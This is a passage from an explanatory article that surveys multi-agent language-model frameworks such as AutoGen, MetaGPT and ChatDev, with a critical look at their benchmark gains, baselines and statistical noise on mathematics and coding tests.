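# Multi-agent LLM frameworks: how they divide work, and what they gain on mathematics and coding

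## What a multi-agent framework is and how its gains are measured

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several language-model agents on one task and combines their work. Developers use these frameworks mainly for jobs with many steps, such as repairing a program or searching for a proof. The agents can all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, or each can run on a different model. Research on these frameworks is recent. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 studies of agent systems that write code and found no peer-reviewed studies from 2022, 11 from 2023 and 42 from 2024. Better performance was the most common reason for using several agents. Whether several agents do perform better depends heavily on what they are compared with, and a single quick answer from one model is easy to beat.

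### What an agent is

A language model takes in text and returns text, in units (tokens) of about a word or less. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, a memory of the conversation and, usually, tools. Suppose the job is to fix a bug. The program that runs the agent puts the instructions, the bug report and a list of tools into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. The model returns a command, such as one to open a file. The program executes the command, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a finished answer or the budget runs out.

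Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the memory update as

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the latest action, $o_t$ its result, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". On their definition a system with one such loop is a single agent however many tools it uses, and it stays one if the model rereads and corrects its own work.

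Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the methods page for a coding test that this research group runs, describes a very simple loop. The model takes one action, then sees the output and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It has a command line and two tools for editing files. Every call sends the whole conversation back through the model, so total token use grows with the square of the number of calls. A run of 40 steps therefore reads roughly four times as many tokens as a run of 20. By the same reasoning, two agents with 20 steps each would read about half as many tokens as one agent with 40, provided that neither needed to know what the other had done.

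### What the framework adds

A multi-agent framework supplies definitions of the agents, a way to pass messages between them, a rule for which agent acts next and a rule for stopping. AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and three universities, has a simple version of each.

In *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a developer defines an agent by giving it a role and backing it with a language model, a tool, a person or some mix of these. Every agent can send and receive messages and generate replies. In a two-agent conversation, each message automatically triggers a reply to its sender, so nobody has to choose the next speaker. Larger groups can have a manager that selects the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to everyone else. Two agents that answer each other automatically might never finish, so the developer also sets a stopping rule, either in code (a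 maximum number of replies) or in plain English (an instruction to send an agreed word when the task is complete).

The label "multi-agent" does not reliably indicate how many model loops a system runs. An AutoGen agent does not have to contain a model, and one of the two standard agents can just run the code that the other writes. Kim and colleagues count only agents with a language model behind them, so by their definition that pair is a single agent with a code runner.

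The basic designs date from 2023. In CAMEL, two agents talked to each other, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. ChatDev and MetaGPT extended this role-playing to a whole software company, with agents as managers, programmers and testers. AutoGen had no fixed roles and let developers program the conversation.

### Who may talk to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of messages it permits between agents. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, whose differences can be illustrated with the task of writing a Python function that converts text such as "1h30m" into a number of minutes and rejects malformed input. A single agent would write the function, test it on some examples, perhaps find that it fails on "45m", and fix it, all in one context.

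In an *independent* topology, three agents each receive the whole request and write their own function without seeing one another's work. A last step collects the results. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step only joins the outputs, without voting on or comparing them, so a function that fails on "45m" goes through with the rest. They deliberately left out these checks to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of catching errors. A practical system would benefit from a vote or a test run at this point.

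In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator assigns the parsing to one worker, the rejection of bad input to another and the tests to a third. The workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. When the tests fail on "45m", the orchestrator receives the failure and passes it to the parsing worker, and a new round begins.

*Decentralized* agents have no orchestrator and can all write to each other. Each drafts the whole function, then keeps reading the other two drafts and revising its own for a set number of rounds or until they agree. One draft that handles "45m" correctly may be enough to correct the other two, but a mistake shared by two drafts can also spread to the third.

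A *hybrid* team keeps the orchestrator and the assigned parts but allows some direct messages between workers. For example, the worker on tests can message the worker on parsing to check whether "90m" is valid input.

The number of model calls rises quickly with the number of agents and rounds. If each agent makes ten calls per round, a single agent makes ten in all, three independent agents make about 30, and three agents in a centralized or decentralized team make about 60 over two rounds, plus a few for any orchestrator. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overheads, relative to a single agent, of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid ones.

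Another, less visible drawback is that details get lost between agents. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context, while agents in a team have to condense theirs into messages. If the worker on parsing accepts capitals, as in "1H30M", but doesn't mention this in its message, the worker on bad input may well write a check that rejects them.

### Splitting, checking and trying again

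People say that agents "collaborate" when they split a task, check one another's work, or each attempt the same task. Many systems mix these, and you can't tell from the topology which ones a system uses. An orchestrator can give agents different parts of a program, copies of the same problem, or a draft to check for faults.

Splitting work, checking it and making repeated attempts are best considered separately, because a single agent can compete with each in a different way. Splitting helps if the parts are fairly separate, and the alternative is one agent that keeps the whole task in context. Checking helps if mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid, but one agent can also run tests or reread its own draft. One model can also make repeated attempts without exchanging any messages, though it needs some way to identify a correct answer when one appears.

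The gain from sampling many solutions depends on how reliably a correct one can be picked out. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem from one model and trained a second model to score them. Returning the top-scoring solution helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. With one of their smaller models, accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell. They attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the second model scores highly, which a wider search eventually finds.

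### The tests

Much of the evidence on mathematics and code comes from a few public benchmarks. GSM8K, also from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Answers are graded only on whether the final result matches the reference.

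For code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a hand-written set of 164 short Python functions to complete from a description. Each function has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a similar set of 974 beginners' tasks with three tests each and a median reference solution of five lines.

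SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's job. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, after 93 developers screened a larger set for vague descriptions and unfair tests. An agent gets the issue and the code base and must produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke.

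Several of these tests no longer tell strong models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models show no statistically reliable difference and their scores are near the ceiling. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied are saturated, and HumanEval is their opening example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, as saturated too, and several recent reports on frontier models leave it out. GSM8K is easier than MATH, and MBPP is similar to HumanEval, so neither is likely to separate the best models.

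GSM8K also contains faulty questions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% had serious errors, while Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, cites a review that put the share of invalid questions at 42%. The two estimates presumably rest on very different standards, but even by the lower one, a gain of a point or two means little.

SWE-bench Verified has become a less reliable measure for other reasons. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model they probed could also reproduce the original fix, or details of the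 problem text, for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve none of those 82 without having memorized the answers, the highest score it could reach without memorization would be about 84%, not far above the top score.

Rasheed and colleagues counted 29 studies that tested multi-agent systems on HumanEval, 18 on MBPP, and six on SWE-bench. So much of the published evidence on multi-agent coding concerns short, self-contained functions, which leave agents very little work to divide.

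### Baselines

The weakest common baseline is the greedy single pass, where the model answers in one call, choosing the most probable token at each step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced it with self-consistency. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem from one model, with some randomness, and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 percentage points, or 32% in relative terms. Papers do not always make clear which kind of gain they report, and this paper's abstract gives only "+17.9%".

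The model generated each answer in that experiment independently of the others. If a team of agents beats a single greedy pass by 15 points on word problems, the whole gain may therefore come from making more attempts. A comparison that gives the single agent as many tokens as the team is much more informative. Self-consistency also requires answers that can match, such as numbers. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so a plain vote does not work for code.

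Baselines for longer coding tasks can be weak too. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the software around the model. Almost any new framework will look good compared with a baseline near the bottom of that range.

For code the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $m$ samples for a problem, with $m \geq k$, and counting the number $c$ that pass:

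$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible draws of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With ten samples of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-0.3)^5$ gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. Codex, the model introduced with HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the benchmark's problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. But pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% when the benchmark's tests chose among 100. It solved only 44.5% when the choice was instead the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. If a team of coding agents can retry against the scoring tests,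 its score is close to pass@k, even if its developers present it as the result of a single attempt.

### How much of a gain could be chance

A score on a benchmark is an estimate from a limited number of problems. If a system solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a measured success rate is largest when the true rate $p$ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues compared AutoGen with its rivals on 120 of the hardest MATH problems, so the standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/120}$, or about 4.6 percentage points. They also ran some of the systems on the full test set of 5,000 problems, where the maximum is 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks per configuration for SWE-bench Verified to limit the cost of running real code bases, which raises the maximum to about 11 points.

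A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The difference between two systems' scores is noisier because both scores have error. If both systems score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points on 120 problems and 16 points on 20. Systems usually attempt the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem can reduce this error. Without such a comparison, if a team solves 13 of 20 tasks and a single agent solves 10, the 15-point lead is not good evidence that the team is better.

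## Conversation between an agent that writes code and one that runs it

In AutoGen's simplest arrangement, one agent writes Python and a second agent runs it and sends back the output. With GPT-4 as the model, this pair solved 69.48% of the MATH test set in 2023, while GPT-4 alone, which could not run code, solved 55.18%. Running code probably explains most of the gain, since a single agent with a code runner scored almost exactly the same as the pair.

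### The two standard agents

Every AutoGen agent is built on one software class, ConversableAgent, and the framework supplies two ready-made versions. The AssistantAgent calls a language model, by default GPT-4. Its built-in instructions are to solve problems by writing code, correct the code if the output shows an error, and reply "TERMINATE" when the task is complete. The UserProxyAgent represents the user. When a message arrives, it passes on whatever the user types. If the user types nothing, it runs any code in the message and replies with the result.

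The launch post on Microsoft's website for Wu and colleagues' framework sets this up in four lines of Python, which import the library, create the assistant, create the proxy and have the proxy send the first message. The agents then reply to each other automatically, without a separate controller. A developer can change how an agent behaves by replacing its reply function, for instance with one that consults a third agent before answering.

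The proxy's automatic replies contain only an exit code, which is 0 if the program ran without an error, and whatever the program printed. If the assistant's program doesn't print its answer, the assistant doesn't receive it. AutoGPT, a single-agent program that Wu and colleagues tested for comparison, failed all six attempts at their two sample problems for this reason.

### A problem that needed hints

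One of the MATH problems in the paper asks for the plane that bisects the angle between $3x-6y+2z+5=0$ and $4x-12y+3z-3=0$ and contains the point $(-5,-1,-5)$. The answer must have integer coefficients with no common factor and a positive first coefficient. Wu and colleagues chose it because none of the systems they compared could solve it unaided in three attempts. They then gave every system the same hints. In AutoGen, a person can give hints after changing one setting, which makes the proxy ask for human input at every turn.

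The proxy sends the problem, and the assistant replies with a wrong solution. The code runner is not much help here, because a program based on a wrong idea can still run perfectly well and return an exit code of 0. So the person types the first hint: a point $P=(x,y,z)$ on the bisecting plane is equally far from both given planes, and the assistant should start from that equation. The normal vectors have lengths $\sqrt{9+36+4}=7$ and $\sqrt{16+144+9}=13$, which gives

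$$\frac{|3x-6y+2z+5|}{7}=\frac{|4x-12y+3z-3|}{13}.$$

The second hint is to remove the absolute values by taking two cases. If the expressions inside them have the same sign, then $13(3x-6y+2z+5)=7(4x-12y+3z-3)$, which simplifies to $11x+6y+5z+86=0$. If they have opposite signs, the result is $67x-162y+47z+44=0$. The assistant can do this algebra with sympy, a Python library for exact symbolic mathematics, and the proxy returns the equations of both planes.

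For systems that stop there, a last hint is to use the given point to choose between the two equations. Substituting $(-5,-1,-5)$ into the first gives $-55-6-25+86=0$. The second gives $-364$, so the answer is $11x+6y+5z+86=0$.

With these hints, AutoGen succeeded in all three trials, ChatGPT with Code Interpreter (OpenAI's own tool for running Python) in two, ChatGPT with a Wolfram Alpha plugin in two, and AutoGPT in none. The hints contain the entire method, so the trials measured only whether a system could follow directions and get the algebra right. Three trials on one problem are also too few to distinguish a system that always succeeds from one that usually does.

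### More than two agents

In larger groups, a manager called GroupChatManager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it, so all members share the same context. It selects each speaker by calling a model with a role-play-style prompt.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 12 tasks they had written themselves. One was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest, then save the result to a file. The group consisted of a proxy for human input, an engineer, a critic and an agent that ran code. With GPT-4, the group completed 11 tasks and the ordinary pair completed nine. With GPT-3.5, the scores were nine and eight. These differences are too small, on only 12 tasks, to show that either arrangement is better.

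The pair's trouble with stopping is much clearer. It had termination failures on nine of the 12 tasks with GPT-3.5 and three with GPT-4, while the group had none. In one example, the two agents ended up repeating themselves. These failures presumably explain why the pair averaged 9.9 model calls per task with GPT-3.5, compared with 5.3 for the group of four. The group used more calls with the role-play prompt (5.3 with GPT-3.5 and 4.5 with GPT-4) than with a plainer, task-based prompt for choosing speakers (4), although the paper credits the role-play prompt with saving calls. The group did complete two or three more tasks with the role-play prompt.

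### The mathematics results

Wu and colleagues ran the standard pair, without human help, on all 5,000 MATH test problems. The pair scored 14.3 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone, a relative gain of 26%. The standard error of the difference is about one point, so chance can't explain the gain.

The AutoGen paper also compared more systems on 120 problems from the hardest level, 20 from each of six subjects, leaving out geometry. AutoGen came first, ahead of ChatGPT with Code Interpreter and ChatGPT with the Wolfram Alpha plugin. A debate system, in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a moderator decides, did worse than plain GPT-4. A LangChain agent that could run Python and used ReAct prompting, which alternates reasoning with actions, also did worse than GPT-4. The full test left out these two systems because they had not beaten GPT-4, and the ChatGPT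 products because someone had to operate them by hand under an hourly message limit.

Those 120 problems are too few to rank the leading systems unless the gap between them is large. For scores near 50%, two standard errors of the difference come to about 13 points, or 16 problems. Comparing two systems problem by problem can detect a somewhat smaller gap. If $d$ problems are solved by exactly one of the two systems, the leader must solve about $2\sqrt{d}$ more of them than the other. With 30 such problems, that is 11 problems, or nine points.

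A larger test gives a better check on AutoGen's lead over Code Interpreter. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), posted in August 2023, the same month the AutoGen paper first appeared, reported that GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a single agent, scored 69.69% on MATH, 0.21 points above AutoGen. On 5,000 problems, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.9 points. The two papers used different prompts and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, so a small advantage either way remains possible, but the results show no sign of a general advantage for the pair of agents.

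The near-tie also shows how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues used a baseline of 42.2% for GPT-4 without code, so their single agent gained 27.5 points. AutoGen scored about the same but gained 14.3 points, because Wu and colleagues' GPT-4 baseline was 13 points higher.

### Python or conversation?

In its launch post, Microsoft presented the pair as a way to build "an enhanced version of ChatGPT + Code Interpreter + plugins". This is fair because only the assistant calls a model, so ChatGPT with Code Interpreter is the natural comparison for Wu and colleagues' system.

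One of Wu and colleagues' sample problems shows what the code runner contributes. It asks for the exact simplified form of

$$\frac{\sqrt{160}}{\sqrt{252}}\times\frac{\sqrt{245}}{\sqrt{108}}.$$

AutoGen's assistant wrote a few lines of sympy, and the proxy returned $5\sqrt{42}/27$, which is correct. In the printed LangChain example, the agent wrote almost the same program with Python's ordinary math library and got 1.2001..., the correct value but in the wrong form. The debating agents could not run code and made calculation errors in all three attempts. ChatGPT with the Wolfram Alpha plugin received the answer in two equivalent forms and usually chose the wrong one.

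*TaskGen* (2024) isolates the effect of coding tools more directly by testing a single GPT-4o agent on 100 of the hardest MATH problems, with and without functions for writing and debugging code. The agent solved 71% with them and 44% without. This 27-point gain, achieved without a second agent, is about four standard errors and nearly twice AutoGen's gain over plain GPT-4.

Running code repeatedly is more useful than running it once. Zhou and colleagues varied the prompt to limit how often their agent could use Python. Allowing one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points over allowing none, and removing the limit raised it considerably further, especially on hard problems. An agent with no limit can work in short steps, notice an error or an implausible result, and change its approach. AutoGen's two agents follow the same cycle, except that the agent writing the code receives the results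 as messages from the other agent.

Zhou and colleagues also asked their agent to check its own answers. Checking in words left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 69.29%. Checking with code required a one-clause change to the prompt and raised accuracy to 73.54%, four points above AutoGen. The improvement was largest in number theory, from 77.2% to 85.6%, and smallest in prealgebra, from 86.3% to 86.5%.

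They then sampled 16 solutions to each problem and took a vote weighted by the outcome of these checks. An answer $a$ receives the score

$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_{v} w_v\, n_{a,v},$$

where $n_{a,v}$ is the number of solutions that give answer $a$ and have check result $v$ (true, uncertain or false), and $w_v$ is the weight of that result. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If three solutions give 12 but fail their own checks, and two give 15 and pass, then 15 wins by 2 to 0.6, although a simple majority would pick 12. The weighted vote reached 84.32%. That is nearly 15 points above AutoGen, from one model whose 16 attempts never exchanged a message, though at a much higher cost than a single attempt.

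The conversation may still add something. The LangChain agent could also run Python but did worse than plain GPT-4, so a code runner is not enough by itself. Wu and colleagues note that the agent's prompt style was designed mainly for models older than ChatGPT, and they found that the agent could stop with an error when the software failed to parse the model's output. AutoGen's instructions and error-correction loop were evidently better suited to GPT-4.

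*MathChat* (2023), the paper on AutoGen's forerunner, compares a chat between a GPT-4 agent and a code-running proxy with other prompts that also have GPT-4 write code. According to a summary published by AG2, a project that grew out of AutoGen, the chat did about 6% better than basic prompting and the other strategies, with a 15% increase in algebra. So the chat format may well help, but by much less than 14 points.

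Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that conversation and simple role-playing are insufficient without more capable agents. In their preliminary trials, CAMEL, the role-playing pair of agents from earlier in 2023, could not solve most problems. They attributed this mainly to its inability to execute code.

### A separate agent to check the code

The paper's main coding example is OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as how costs would change if a supplier stopped shipping to one coffee roastery. In the AutoGen version, a Commander agent passes the user's question to a Writer, which produces code. The Commander sends the code to a Safeguard, which checks it for malicious instructions or leaks of private information. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the output to the user. If the Safeguard objects or the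 code fails, the Commander returns the code to the Writer with details of the problem.

Wu and colleagues report that AutoGen cut OptiGuide's core code from over 430 lines to 100, which saves the developer work but has no effect on how well the agents perform. They also report that users' time fell about threefold, from 4 minutes 35 seconds per question with ChatGPT and Code Interpreter to about 1.5 minutes. That figure comes from one expert programmer and ten questions, and both systems answered eight of the ten correctly. Here again, only one of the systems had the right tool. Code Interpreter could not run Gurobi, the optimization software the task required, so the programmer had to copy its code into a terminal and run it by hand.

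The experiment on the Safeguard is more informative, because it really does compare one model-backed agent with two. Wu and colleagues prepared 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe. In one version a single agent both wrote the code and judged its safety, and in the other the Writer and Safeguard were separate. They scored the judgments with

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts unsafe cases correctly flagged, $FP$ safe cases wrongly flagged and $FN$ unsafe cases missed. Separating the agents raised $F_1$ by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5. Their text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, the GPT-4 gain amounts to about eight fewer mistakes in 100: ten mistakes, evenly split between false alarms and misses, give an $F_1$ of 0.90, and two give 0.98.

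Wu and colleagues suggest that keeping each agent's memory separate prevents shortcuts and hallucinations. This is plausible, because an agent that has just written some code still has its reasons for writing it in context when it judges whether the code is safe. The much larger gain with the weaker model suggests that GPT-4 could both write code and judge its safety fairly well in one context.

A third agent also helped in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in a simulated house. Adding this "grounding" agent raised average success on 134 tasks from 54% to 69%. It supplied basic facts, such as that you have to take an object before you can examine it, at the start of each task and whenever the assistant repeated an action three times. The researchers had chosen the facts by studying failed attempts. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same facts in its instructions,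 so the 15-point gain may come from better information rather than from another agent.

### AutoGen since 2023

Microsoft released a successor to AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, in 2025. AG2, a fork (a separately maintained copy of the code), continues AutoGen's original design. Some examples in AG2's documentation install a package called "autogen" and build on the ConversableAgent class, and AG2's website lists Wu and colleagues' paper among the project's own research.

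*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework with two other frameworks, LangGraph and Lobster, and with its own system, which learns whom each agent should exchange messages with in each round. In that system, an agent can work alone, broadcast to everyone, query one other agent, collect everyone's output, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. The tests used two models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS:120B and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and seven benchmarks: two for code, one of general multiple-choice questions and four for competition mathematics. The baseline was one direct prompt to the same model.

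Three of the four mathematics sets have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes a score by 3.3 points. The fourth has 100. The table shows the total number of problems solved across all four sets, calculated from the published percentages.

| System | GPT-OSS: average of seven benchmarks | GPT-OSS: mathematics solved, of 190 | Gemini: average of seven benchmarks | Gemini: mathematics solved, of 190 |
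|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 48.7% | 39 | 52.7% | 45 |
| LangGraph | 56.4% | 66 | 60.0% | 57 |
| Lobster | 60.6% | 54 | 59.0% | 54 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 64.7% | 76 | 64.9% | 74 |
| AutoGen | 68.6% | 87 | 63.4% | 65 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 72.7% | 95 | 66.9% | 79 |

AutoGen's advantage over a direct prompt is still largest in mathematics. With GPT-OSS, it raised the number of problems solved from 39 to 87, a far larger increase than chance would produce. With Gemini, it solved 20 more problems, a gain of a little over two standard errors. Code left less room for improvement, since the direct prompt already scored about 90% on HumanEval with either model, and AutoGen added about five points.

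The order of the frameworks is much less certain. AutoGen solved 11 more mathematics problems than its successor with GPT-OSS but nine fewer with Gemini, and each difference has a standard error of about ten problems. Agent Q-Mix led AutoGen by eight problems with one model and 14 with the other, which is not decisive either. On 250 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, Jiang and colleagues report that their system came first with 20.8%, four questions ahead of Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph, which both scored 19.2%.

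The comparison also has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' test against plain GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues' only single-agent baseline is the direct prompt, with no tools or repeated attempts. On mathematics, their own team has three agents that exchange messages for three rounds and a final agent that combines the answers. Their results show that these systems beat a use of the same model that takes very little compute.

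More communication also has drawbacks. On the 70 multiple-choice questions, Lobster used 97,000 tokens with GPT-OSS, while most of the multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. Jiang and colleagues call Lobster a single-agent baseline when they compare token use, but list it among the multi-agent frameworks when they report accuracy. Lobster answered 87.1% correctly and AutoGen 81.4%, a difference of four questions. When they replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, AutoGen's accuracy on these questions fell by ten points and Agent Q-Mix's by about three.

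*EffGen* (2026), which introduces a rival framework, tested AutoGen with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of fairly small open models, on mathematics problems that call for running code. AutoGen's results depended heavily on the difficulty of the problems. On an easier set, it beat the model alone at every size, by 12 to 21 points. On a harder set, it was level with the model alone or slightly behind at three of the five sizes, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 15.4% to 7.1%. The largest model scored 26.5% alone, 30.7% with AutoGen and 45.8% with Smolagents, another agent library. EffGen came first throughout, as new frameworks usually do in their developers' own tests, but that doesn't explain the 15-point gap between AutoGen and Smolagents on the same model, so the way a framework prompts a model to use code evidently matters a great deal.

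When answering questions from retrieved documents, AutoGen did worse than the raw model in all four reported comparisons, by 7.5 to 24 points.

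## Dividing software work by role

In MetaGPT's simulated software company, each agent has a fixed job and passes documents to the others. Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval problems, compared with the then-accepted figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. A fairer test of GPT-4 removes most of that 19-point gap, and the remainder roughly equals MetaGPT's gain from running its code.

### From request to program

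*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines five roles that work in a fixed order. One of its examples is a colour meter, a desktop program that shows the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse.

The product manager takes the user's request and writes a *product requirements document*. For the colour meter, this contains three goals, user stories, a comparison with five existing colour pickers and a pool of requirements. The architect reads this document and writes a *system design*, which lists the files, defines the data structures and interfaces, and includes a diagram of which part calls which. The colour meter's design has four files and uses Python's standard GUI library to display the numbers and an image library to read the pixel.

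The project manager turns the design into a task list, with one task per file, and the engineer writes the code. The architect has made most of the decisions by then, and Hong and colleagues remark that the engineer needs only basic programming skills. Last, the QA engineer, or tester, looks for bugs and writes unit tests, short programs that each check one part of the code. The paper's sample test file checks that a colour picker starts out black and accepts white as a new colour, but the line that imports the colour picker is inside a comment, so both tests would stop with an error if someone ran the file as printed.

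Agents publish these documents to a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs. The architect, for instance, follows the requirements document and can ignore the tester's reports. An agent acts only once everything it depends on is in the pool, so an engineer that needs both the design and the task list waits for both. These dependencies set the order of work, so MetaGPT, unlike AutoGen's group manager, doesn't have to call a model to choose the next speaker. But an agent waits only for the documents to exist, so the engineer will start even if the design is bad.

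Hong and colleagues chose documents because free conversation distorts information as it passes from one agent to the next. Role-playing agents can also waste messages on pleasantries, such as asking whether a colleague has had lunch. The subscriptions are meant to keep irrelevant material out of each agent's context.

### Conversation in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also simulates a software company, but its agents work through conversation. It divides a project into design, coding and testing. Coding is split into writing the program and completing it, and testing into a code review and a system test, which makes five subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask, an instructor and an assistant, as in CAMEL. In the code review, for example, a reviewer instructs a programmer. The conversation ends when they agree, when two successive changes leave the code as it was, or after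 ten rounds. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, which keeps the context short.

Agents in such pairs tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or give empty replies. To prevent this, ChatDev starts each subtask by giving both agents a prompt with their roles, the goal and the conditions for stopping. It also uses "communicative dehallucination", in which the assistant responds to vague instructions by asking the instructor for specifics before answering, such as the exact name of a library the program needs. Otherwise, the assistant might guess the name or leave a placeholder in the code. MetaGPT's engineer mostly has to resolve such doubts from the documents.

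### The 2023 results

MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on a 427-task version of MBPP, with one submission per problem. After early versions missed errors in review, Hong and colleagues had the engineer agent write and run its own unit tests, then debug the code, for up to three retries. Both scores include this feature, which added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, or about seven and 23 problems.

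The choice of baseline matters more. Hong and colleagues took the 67% for GPT-4 from OpenAI's technical report, but they also ran GPT-4 on HumanEval themselves, five times in each of three settings. It averaged 72.4% with a plain request, 80.0% when told to return only Python code, and 81.2% when the code was extracted automatically from its reply. MetaGPT without code execution scored 81.7%, less than one problem better than that last baseline.

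The full system's lead over the same baseline is 4.7 points. With 164 problems, the standard error of this difference is around four points, so even this lead could be due to chance. HumanEval's short functions also don't need a requirements document. A fairer baseline would have been one GPT-4 agent that could run its own tests and retry three times.

Hong and colleagues built SoftwareDev, a set of 70 requests for whole programs, to test frameworks on larger jobs. They compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of them: five simple games, a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database. People graded each program's executability from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed, each usually up to three lines long.

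| Average on SoftwareDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |

The documents and the code execution seem to have helped in different ways. MetaGPT scored high on executability even without running its code, so something else in its design must explain its lead over ChatDev on that measure. It needed about as many human corrections as ChatDev without code execution, and nearly two thirds fewer with it. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues emphasize tokens per line instead, but that measure makes longer programs look more efficient. Across all 70 tasks, the version that didn't run code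 cost $1.12 per project and averaged 3.36 for executability, so the seven tasks were probably relatively easy.

Qian and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which ChatDev outperformed MetaGPT, reversing the earlier ranking. They used ChatGPT-3.5 and drew on a set of 1,200 software requests. ChatDev's programs ran 88% of the time and MetaGPT's 41%. Their overall quality score multiplies three measures: the share of programs that run, the share without placeholders, and the similarity between a language model's numerical representations of the code and the request. ChatDev scored 0.395, MetaGPT 0.152 and GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one step, 0.142. None of the three measures tests whether the program does what the user wanted. ChatDev also took about nine times as long as GPT-Engineer and used three times as many tokens.

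The choice of model may explain part of the reversal. In Hong and colleagues' tests on five tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 for executability with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Still, each team found its own system clearly better on tasks and measures it had chosen.

### Taking the roles away

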